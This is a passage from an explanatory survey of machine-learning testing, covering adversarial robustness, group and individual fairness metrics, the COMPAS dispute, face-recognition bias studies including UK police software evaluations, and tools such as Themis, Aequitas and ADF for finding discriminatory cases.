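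A model that passes an adversarial test, however, can still do badly on other kinds of altered input. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and three adversarially trained ones on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, although adversarial training does help with corruptions on average. The objection is therefore right that a high score is evidence of robustness to small pixel changes and little else.

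Physical patches need a different threat model. The attacker prints a pattern and sticks it on or near an object, so the change covers only a small area but can be as strong as the printer allows. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture and can change those pixels by many times the 8/255 limit. The patch must also work from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimize its average effect over many simulated views. Testers should also print and photograph the patch, because printing changes colours and fine detail.

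Certification is a long way from covering such attacks. In one set of problems in the 2026 verification competition, a camera moves while photographing indoor objects, and one of the limits on its movement is a shift of 0.01 mm.

### Language models

Language models have no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit. An attacker can write any text, and a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Many evaluations instead use a fixed collection of adversarial prompts and report how often the model resists them.

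Such a score tends to overstate robustness, as early tests of image defences did, because the prompts were written before the defence or without regard to it. A real attacker can observe how the model responds and adjust. Once a collection is public, developers can also train on it or on similar prompts, which raises the score even if the model remains just as vulnerable to new wording. A low score on a fixed set does show a weakness, but a high score needs support from testers who know the defence, have time to adapt to it and report how much effort they put in.

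## How are differences between demographic groups measured?

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as an error rate, to be about equal across demographic groups. A tester runs the model on many people's data, sorts the results by a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity, and compares the groups. Unlike a robustness test, this doesn't alter the inputs. The choice of statistic matters because a model can treat two groups equally by one statistic and very unequally by another.

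### Four measures on one example

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 papers, defines three widely used measures. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a model to accept the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate, the share of qualified people the model accepts, to be the same for each group. Equalized odds requires this and also that the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people the model accepts, be the same for each group. A fourth common measure, equal precision or predictive parity, requires the same share of accepted people in each group to be qualified.

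Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan. Group A has 500 qualified applicants, meaning people who would repay, and group B has 200. A model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
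| All applicants accepted | 450 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 |

The four measures give these results:

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Pr[accepted] | 45% | 24% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Pr[accepted, given qualified] | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The same, and Pr[accepted, given unqualified] | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Yes |
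| Equal precision | Pr[qualified, given accepted] | 89% | 67% | No |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. However, a third of the loans to group B default, compared with a ninth of those to group A. Among all applicants, qualified or not, the model accepts those from group A almost twice as often as those from group B.

Testers can calculate demographic parity without knowing who is qualified. Equal precision depends on how many of the accepted applicants repay, which a lender eventually finds out. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which the lender never learns. But demographic parity ignores qualifications, so a model could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the applicants from group A and accepting people from group B at random.

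Equal opportunity doesn't measure how a model treats people who should get a negative result. That may be acceptable for loans, where wrongly approving an applicant mostly costs the lender money, but not when a positive result harms the person, as when a program wrongly matches someone's face to a suspect's.

### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The model in the example fails two of the measures because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows why no adjustment to the model can avoid this. With p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision, it is

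FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a group of n people, of whom a fraction p are qualified, the model accepts TPR × p × n qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × n unqualified ones. It therefore accepts FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) unqualified people for each qualified one. By the definition of precision (PPV), this ratio also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the identity FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

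The right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 for group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 for group B. Both equal 0.10, the false positive rate in the example. To raise precision to 89% in group B as well, with the same true positive rate, a developer would have to lower that group's false positive rate to 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 2.5%. The model would then accept 10% of the unqualified people in group A but only 2.5% of those in group B, so equalized odds would no longer hold.

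Demographic parity is even harder to achieve. To accept 45% of group B, the model would have to accept 450 people, of whom at most 200 could be qualified.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes, and it is mild if the base rates are close. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 20%, equal precision would require a false positive rate of 8.2% in group B, compared with 10% in group A, and many testers would tolerate that difference.

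### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and US courts have used its scores in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. It is not a deep learning model, but the identity applies to any method that sorts people into two classes. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime within two years.

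| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Charged again, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because its mistakes more often disadvantaged them. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated medium or high risk. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been rated low risk.

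Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the ratings meant about the same thing for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, roughly six in ten were charged again, whatever their race. A judge sees the rating but doesn't know what the defendant will do, so on this view the rating's reliability is what matters. Northpointe also objected that false positive rates depend on the base rate, so they can differ between groups even if the program applies the same standard to everyone.

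By the identity, this reply explains most of ProPublica's gap. Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 65% for both groups. With Broward County's base rates, its false positive rates would still be about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for White defendants. That gap is 18 percentage points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

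The gap is still harmful, because a wrong rating can keep a person in jail until trial, and Black defendants were harmed by such mistakes more often. Both sides also used data on new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the same behaviour leads to more charges there. The measured base rates would then differ more than the real ones, and equal precision in predicting charges would not mean equal precision in predicting crimes.

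Both sides had done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagreed about which error matters, and more test data could not have settled that. Chen and colleagues conclude that each definition of fairness may need its own test oracle. A team that chooses a definition after seeing the results can usually find one that its model passes.

### Intersectional groups and *Gender Shades*

Comparing one attribute at a time can hide a difference completely. For example, a model might accept every White man and every Black woman but reject every White woman and every Black man. If the four groups are the same size, its acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, White people and Black people. The difference shows up only in a comparison of intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes.

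The best-known demonstration with real software, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and skin type.

IBM's program misclassified 12% of the faces. Its error rate was 20.3% for women and 5.6% for men, and 22.4% for darker-skinned people and 3.2% for lighter-skinned people. It was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's program and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, also did worst on darker-skinned women.

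When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, the three companies had reduced their programs' error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had error rates above 20% for this group.

### Face recognition at NIST

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily. In one-to-one tests, a program checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many tests, it searches a database for a face, as in a police investigation.

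NIST's first large study of demographic differences, in 2019, tested 189 face recognition programs on about 18 million photographs. False matches, in which a program mistakes two different people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. In one-to-one tests, most programs had higher false match rates for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. But several programs developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Missed matches varied much less between groups.

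Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading programs changed in NIST's September 2026 one-to-one results but the gaps between demographic groups persisted. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists: in March 2025, even the top-performing system confused West African women over 65 with other people 358 times as often as it did Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

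A ratio like this compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how often anyone is affected. If the men's rate were one in a million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That rate could be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but a search that compares one face with millions of others would produce many false matches.

### A test of police face-matching software

The UK's National Physical Laboratory ran the most detailed public test of this kind on software in police use. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), evaluates version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the program used to search the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the test and published the report in December 2025, though the report is dated October.

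Police use the program after a crime, when they have a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. They run about 25,000 searches a month on a database of about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The program gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches. If police set a threshold, the program returns only matches that score above it.

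The laboratory used photographs of 401 people. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets under 18. Ninety-eight were Asian, 111 were Black, 168 were White, and 24 were of mixed or other ethnicity. The photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The test database contained about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups.

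The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database. The share that returned the right person is the true positive rate. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches after removing the person's photograph, so anyone the program returned was a false match. The share of these searches that returned somebody is the false positive rate.

With no threshold, the program ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more. It could not process the remaining picture. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the person is not in the database. The next table shows the results with thresholds.

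| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

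At 0.8, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the 5.5% for Black people as a group came almost entirely from women. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0%, although that difference could be due to chance. Looking at sex (3.8% for women, 1.5% for men) and ethnicity separately would not have revealed this pattern. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

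Whether a higher threshold makes the program fairer depends on whether a tester measures the gap as a difference or a ratio. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the Black and White false match rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rises from about 4 to more than 130. The rates clearly differ at 0.80, but the ratio is very imprecise because the White rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as one would expect if all the false matches in that group came from a single person's photographs.

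At the 0.9 setting, the program made no false matches, but it missed more people. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people who were in the database. Black men, who had few false matches at 0.8, were found least often, at 83.0%. Equalized odds fails at both settings because the groups' false positive rates differ at 0.8 and their true positive rates differ at 0.9.

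The laboratory didn't report precision, which depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database. If that person were there in one search in ten, then at a threshold of 0.8, about 99% of the searches for White women that returned anyone would include the right person, but only 53% of those for Black women would. If the person were there in half of searches, the figure for Black women would rise to 91%. An officer who has learned from experience to trust the program may therefore trust it too much for some groups.

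### Who appears in the results

An error in a loan model affects the applicant, but the National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match in a police search affects the person in the database whom the program wrongly returns. The false positive rates above are grouped by the demographic group of the person in the search picture, so they don't directly measure this harm. Most, but not all, of the people wrongly returned belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture.

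The laboratory therefore also counted how often people from each group appeared as the top result when the person being searched for was not in the database. It weighted the searches in several ways, including one that matched the mix of ethnicity and sex among people arrested in England and Wales. The table compares each group's share of arrests with its share of false top matches at a threshold of 0.7.

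| | Share of searches, based on arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is partly right, since Black women made up 37% of the false top matches when all six groups were searched for equally often, and 9% when the mix of searches followed the arrest figures. But 9% is still about nine times their share of the searches, while White men's share of false matches is less than half their share of searches. The test database also contained as many Black women as White men, unlike a real custody database, so the actual shares will be different.

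### Three conditions for an equitable system

The laboratory has three conditions for calling a system equitable, and its later report on the replacement software makes clear that any one of them is enough:

1. Performance does not vary between demographic groups, for instance because there are no false matches at the chosen threshold.
2. Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
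3. Performance varies, but the variation is inconsequential for the people concerned in the way the system is actually used.

The condition about statistical significance is the weakest, because a small enough test will rarely find a significant difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the program made false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for Black men or White people. The laboratory describes this variation as too small to be assessed as statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women, so the lack of significance reflects the size of the test as much as the software's performance.

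Error rates don't measure harm, so deciding which differences are inconsequential takes a separate judgement. The laboratory says that a missed match generally has little impact on the person in the search picture, because police treat that person as absent from the database. By that reasoning, the ethnic differences at 0.9 matter little. But the Home Office says that the searches also help to identify missing and dead people, and a program that finds fewer Black people is less useful to their families.

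All three conditions concern only the software's output. The laboratory did not test whether the officers who review the matches correct the software's errors or add to them.

### The dispute over the police threshold

The Home Office has not said which threshold police use. Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the report came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

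The council acknowledges in its documents that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex, but objects that it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the reporters that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

It is unknown how many useful leads police lost by raising the threshold. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches, but leads from police searches fell far more steeply. Perhaps most of the lost leads were false. Or perhaps true matches score much lower on blurry pictures than on the laboratory's clear ones, and the higher threshold removed many of them. The percentages fit both explanations, so police would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads to find out which is right.

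The Home Office's *Summary* gives a clue to the police's current setting, at which it says the program returned the true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rates differ most in percentage points. The *Summary* also says that the program is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold is 0.8 or lower, those circumstances include the ordinary use of the program.

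The government defends these searches by citing human review. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check every match, and police are not allowed to act on a match alone. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches, although Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

Outside bodies had little chance to examine any of this. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report dates from April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular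 contact with the Home Office and police.

### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same people's photographs. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), all 3,513 searches for people in the database ranked the right photograph first. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false match was 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. Any threshold between these two scores gives no errors for any group, so the system meets the laboratory's strictest condition.

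Differences reappear outside that range. At a lower threshold of 2,010, the overall false positive rate was 5.0%, with 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a much higher threshold of 7,727, the program found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black people. It found fewer Black women (90.2%) than Black men (95.3%), whereas the old program did better on Black women.

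The new program still looks better when the two programs have similar overall false positive rates. At an overall rate of 2.0%, the new program's rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people. At an overall rate of 2.7%, the old program's rate was 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people.

The error-free range may not hold in police work. In the test, the eyes were about 200 pixels apart in each picture and every face was in focus, because the photographers retook blurred shots. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold. A blurry picture can lower the score of a true match, which narrows the gap between true and false matches. The police database is also more than 100 times as large as the one in the test, so it contains many more strangers who might look like the person in the picture.

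Here, the fairness test needs to include a robustness test. The laboratory could blur the same photographs in steps, rerun the searches at each step and see when the groups' results begin to differ.

### What the police inspectorate found

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is up from 56% before the brief rise in the threshold in 2024, though a change in the pictures that police submit could also have raised the share.

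The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators acted on a match without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases, officers who relied too heavily on a match took inappropriate action. Auditors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

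These findings weaken the government's defence, because human review can make up for biased software only if the reviewers treat a match as a lead to check. The findings also confirm that police search with worse pictures than those used in the laboratory.

### Missing and contested group labels

All of these comparisons depend on how people are assigned to groups, which people can disagree about. The laboratory used self-reported ethnicity and combined the answers into three broad groups. Its Asian group included people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, which could hide differences between them. The 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity counted towards the overall results but not the ethnic comparisons.

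*Gender Shades* grouped people by skin type rather than ethnicity, using a six-step scale from dermatology, because ethnic categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different. Skin type is arguably the better label for finding out why a camera-based program fails, but self-described ethnicity is more relevant to whether software harms people who already face discrimination. The study also classified everyone as male or female by appearance and name, so it could not measure errors for people who are neither or whose appearance others misread.

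Demographic labels are often missing. US rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race in applications for credit other than mortgages. These rules are meant to prevent discrimination, but a lender without the data can't easily check for it. Leaving the attribute out of the model does not solve the problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, other information, such as a postcode, is correlated with it.

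Testers sometimes estimate missing demographic labels, for instance from surnames and addresses. Suppose a model's true error rates are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, the groups are the same size, and the estimate assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The people labelled A are then 80% from A and 20% from B, so their error rate is 12%, while the rate for those labelled B is 18%. The measured gap is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

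Labelling mistakes that are not random can instead make the gap look too large. An estimate based on addresses identifies Black people most reliably in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a lender's model also rejects more people in those neighbourhoods because incomes are lower there, the applicants labelled as Black will have a higher rejection rate than Black applicants as a whole.

When only some group labels are missing, a tester can still calculate how much they could affect the error rate. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of the 200 people known to be in group B, an error rate of 10%. Another 50 people did not state their group, and the model is wrong about 20 of them. If those 20 all belong to group B and the other 30 do not, the true rate is 40 out of 220, or 18.2%. If the 30 belong to group B and the 20 do not, it is 20 out of 230, or 8.7%. Reporting this range is more honest than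 dropping the 50 people, who may have had a reason not to answer.

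## How do testers find individual cases of discrimination?

Group statistics are averages, so they can miss unequal treatment of particular people. Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs for people who are similar in relevant respects. Testers look for violations by comparing pairs of nearly identical inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Individual fairness has been studied less than group fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that they concentrated on group fairness.

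### Three definitions

Definitions of individual fairness differ in what they hold fixed when the sensitive attribute changes. Chen and colleagues describe three that testers often use.

Fairness through awareness holds nothing fixed. Instead, somebody has to define a distance d between people, which measures how different they are for the task at hand, and a distance D between outputs. The model f must then satisfy

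D(f(i), f(j)) ≤ d(i, j), for all people i and j

Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under the distance measure d, and the model gives them approval probabilities of 0.70 and 0.85. Their outputs are 0.15 apart, which is more than 0.1, so the model violates the requirement. Testers can apply the definition to almost any task, but the result depends on d, and people may disagree about whether a year out of work makes two applicants different.

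Causal fairness is a metamorphic relation that requires a model's decision to stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. For example, a tester changes "female" to "male" on a loan form and checks whether the decision changes.

Counterfactual fairness holds fixed only the features that the sensitive attribute does not influence. The tester works out what a person's data would have been if they had belonged to the other group, changes every affected feature, and requires the model to give the same output.

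Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £30,000. A woman earns £27,000 and, according to a causal model of the labour market, would have earned £31,000 as a man. If the tester changes only her sex, the lender rejects both versions and so passes the causal test. If the tester also raises her income to £31,000, the lender approves the application and so fails the counterfactual test. Most testing tools use the causal definition, which doesn't require a model of the labour market.

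### Themis

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, built Themis, a tool that measures how often a program violates causal fairness. The tester supplies a list of the valid values for each input characteristic. Themis then works as follows:

1. It picks a random valid value for every characteristic and runs the program on the result.
2. It changes only the sensitive attribute and runs the program again. If the attribute has several other values, it tries them until the output changes or none are left.
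3. If the output changed, it counts the input as a case of discrimination.
4. It repeats these steps until the margin of error is small enough.

The share p of inputs that Themis counts is the causal discrimination score. Once it has tried a minimum number of inputs, Themis calculates the margin of error after r inputs as

z · √(p(1 − p)/r)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a program changes its decision for 13% of applicants and the tester wants a margin of two percentage points, Themis needs about 1,090 random applicants. The formula works badly when discrimination is rare. If no output has changed so far, p is zero, the calculated margin is also zero, and Themis stops as soon as it reaches the minimum. After 100 inputs without a case, the true rate could still be about 3%.

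Galhotra and colleagues use an invented loan program for green and purple people to show what a group comparison can miss. The program gives loans to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. The two groups have equal approval rates, but savings help only green applicants.

The causal score for this program is 42% if savings are distributed alike in both groups. Among applicants in the top 30% by savings, a green applicant always gets a loan and a purple one has a 30% chance, so changing the colour changes the decision 70% of the time. Among the rest, a green applicant never gets a loan and a purple one still has a 30% chance, so the decision changes 30% of the time. Weighting each rate by its share of applicants gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

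To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers tested 20 instances of eight programs. Some used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others used German records to predict whether a person was a good credit risk. Twelve of the 20 came from research on avoiding discrimination.

One of those twelve, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by sex, had a gap of only 0.52 percentage points between men and women. But changing only the sex altered its prediction for 11.27% of inputs, and changing only the race altered it for 38.40%. Another program, trained to be fair by race, did well on race (0.08%) but changed its prediction for 34.50% of inputs when the sex changed. Programs with no protection against discrimination mostly scored better than their protected counterparts.

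The comparison is a little harsh, because the protected programs were designed to equalize group rates, not to ensure causal fairness. They were also simple models such as decision trees, so the figures don't apply to deep networks. But the figures do show that developers can close a group gap and still have a program that favours women in some cases and men in others.

### When the group score can exceed the causal score

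Galhotra and colleagues proved that a program's group score, the gap between the highest and lowest group approval rates, never exceeds its causal score over the full input domain. That domain contains every valid combination of values, so each green applicant can be paired with one purple applicant who is otherwise identical. Suppose there are 100 possible applicants of each colour, and the program approves 60 green and 45 purple applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points. At least 15 of the 100 pairs must then contain one approval and one rejection, so the causal score, which is the share of such pairs, is at least 15%.

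(A few of the study's measured scores break this rule, such as a group score of 8.90% beside a causal score of 7.20%. The likely reason is that both are estimates from random samples.)

In a real population, the twins are not equally common. Consider a program that approves everyone with a high income and ignores colour:

| Number of applicants | Green, high income | Green, low income | Purple, high income | Purple, low income | Group gap | Causal score |
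|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input domain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| Real population | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 30 points | 0% |

In the real population, the program approves 70% of green applicants and 40% of purple ones, although changing an applicant's colour never changes the decision. The theorem fails because 70 green applicants have high incomes, but only 40 purple applicants do.

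Galhotra and colleagues use the term "apparent discrimination" for a score measured on only part of the input domain, such as a company's customers. They think companies should measure it too. In 2016 Amazon used software to decide which US areas would get free same-day delivery. The software left out minority neighbourhoods, often when it included every neighbourhood around them. Because it did not consider race, a causal test on race alone would have found no discrimination.

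### Searching near known cases

Random sampling is good for estimating a rate but slow for collecting examples. Developers often want thousands of examples to retrain the model on, so later tools search for them instead of drawing every input at random.

Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) describe in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, starts with random inputs, as Themis does. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory, 300 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one. Aequitas then searches near each case it finds. Models usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so if changing an applicant's sex changes the decision at 40 working hours a week, it probably will at 41 too.

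Aequitas searches for new cases near a discriminatory input it has already found, using one of three methods. The simplest picks a non-sensitive characteristic at random and raises or lowers it by one step. The second also learns which direction tends to produce new cases, and the third learns both the direction and which characteristics to change. In tests on six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory.

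### Following decision paths

Searching around known cases can leave whole regions of the input space unexplored. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) uses a symbolic method to reach them. For a given input, a program called LIME builds a simple approximation of how the model behaves for similar inputs, and the method turns this approximation into a decision tree. The input follows one path through the tree, such as "income above 40,000, savings below 5,000, age above 30".

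The method reverses one of these conditions, for instance to "savings at least 5,000", and a constraint solver finds an input that fits the new path. The tool then changes the sensitive attribute of that input and compares the outputs. In a test limited to 1,000 inputs, an average of 43.9% of the generated inputs revealed discrimination, compared with 25.2% without the directed part of the search.

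The method's main weakness is that its decision tree only approximates the model, and a deep network's behaviour can be too complicated for a small tree to capture. Building trees and solving constraints also takes time.

### Gradient methods

A tester with access to a network's weights can use its gradients instead. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ADF, which uses gradients in a similar way to adversarial attacks such as projected gradient descent. These attacks push one input across the boundary between two labels, whereas ADF moves two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute towards the boundary and tries to stop with one on each side.

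Suppose a network predicts a high income when its estimated probability reaches 0.5. It gives a woman 0.40 and a man with an otherwise identical record 0.46, so it labels both "low income". If the same change to both records raises each probability by 0.06, they reach 0.46 and 0.52, and only the man is labeled "high income".

ADF works in these steps:

1. Take a real record and make a copy with a different value of the sensitive attribute. If there are several other values, use the one that changes the output most.
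2. If the two records get different labels, save the pair and go to step 5.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for both records. Where the two gradients have the same sign for a non-sensitive attribute, move that attribute by one step in that direction in both records.
4. Cut back any value outside its valid range, then return to step 2. Give up after ten rounds.
5. Search around each saved pair with up to 1,000 further changes. Each one raises or lowers a single attribute at random, and ADF favours attributes with small gradients, because they are the least likely to push both twins onto the same side.

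In the study's worked example, ADF starts with the US census record of a man who works 40 hours a week and whose country of birth is missing. The model gives the same label to a record that is identical except that the person is a woman. In one round of changes to both records, ADF raises the hours to 41, moves three other attributes by one step and replaces the missing country with the last one on the list. The model now gives the two records different labels. In the local search, ADF lowers the hours back to 40 and finds another discriminatory pair.

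Across six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory records as Aequitas. Of the distinct records each method generated, 40.9% were discriminatory for ADF and 18.2% for Aequitas. Aequitas also repeatedly generated records it had already tried. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory records as the symbolic method when each ran for 500 seconds.

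*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, a later tool that refines the search by reusing information from earlier gradients. EIDIG found 19% more cases than the best previous method and ran more than twice as fast.

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measures how much each neuron's output changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. It selects the layer with the largest changes and uses that layer's most affected neurons to guide the search. On the census data, it found an average of 217,855 cases per attribute, 1.6 times as many as EIDIG. It did slightly worse than EIDIG on the COMPAS court data.

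These methods need the network's weights, which a customer or regulator may not have. *MAFT* (2024) instead estimates the gradients from the model's outputs, and its results match EIDIG's. *FairLint-DL* (2026) brings gradient-based testing into the code editor, so that programmers can find cases early in development.

*Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) notes that fairness testing can find cases of discrimination but can't prove that none exist, so some recent tools combine searching with proof. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) again follows decision paths, but does so using constraints that describe the network itself. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) turns the search for a discriminatory pair into an optimization problem for a solver. In more than 80% of comparisons with Fairify, an earlier verifier,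 its method found more cases in less time.

### Changing a face

A tester can change a person's sex on a form by editing one entry, but needs a program to change it in a photograph because the attribute is spread over thousands of pixels.

Zheng and colleagues train a second classifier to recognize sex in photographs, then add a small adversarial change to a photograph to flip that classifier's answer. This is quick, but it's doubtful that it tests for sex discrimination. The change is a faint pattern across most of the pixels, so the person may look the same. If a face detector then fails, the cause may be its weakness to adversarial patterns rather than anything to do with sex.

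*Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents LIMI, a tool that changes the visible face. It uses a generative model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic photograph. The researchers find a boundary between the lists that produce male faces and those that produce female ones. To change a face's sex, they move its list to the mirror position on the other side of the boundary and generate a new photograph.

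They used this to test a network that detects smiles. In an hour, LIMI tried 50,000 cases and found about 5,000 in which the network classified the male and female versions differently. In all the examples they show, the network detected a smile on the woman but not on the man.

A realistic edit can still change features that the tester meant to keep fixed. If the women in the generator's training photographs smile more than the men, moving a face towards "female" may also make it smile more. A different output from the smile detector could then be correct. To check for this, the tester could have people who don't know which version is which judge whether each face is smiling, then discard the pairs in which the two versions get different answers.

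### Changing words and names

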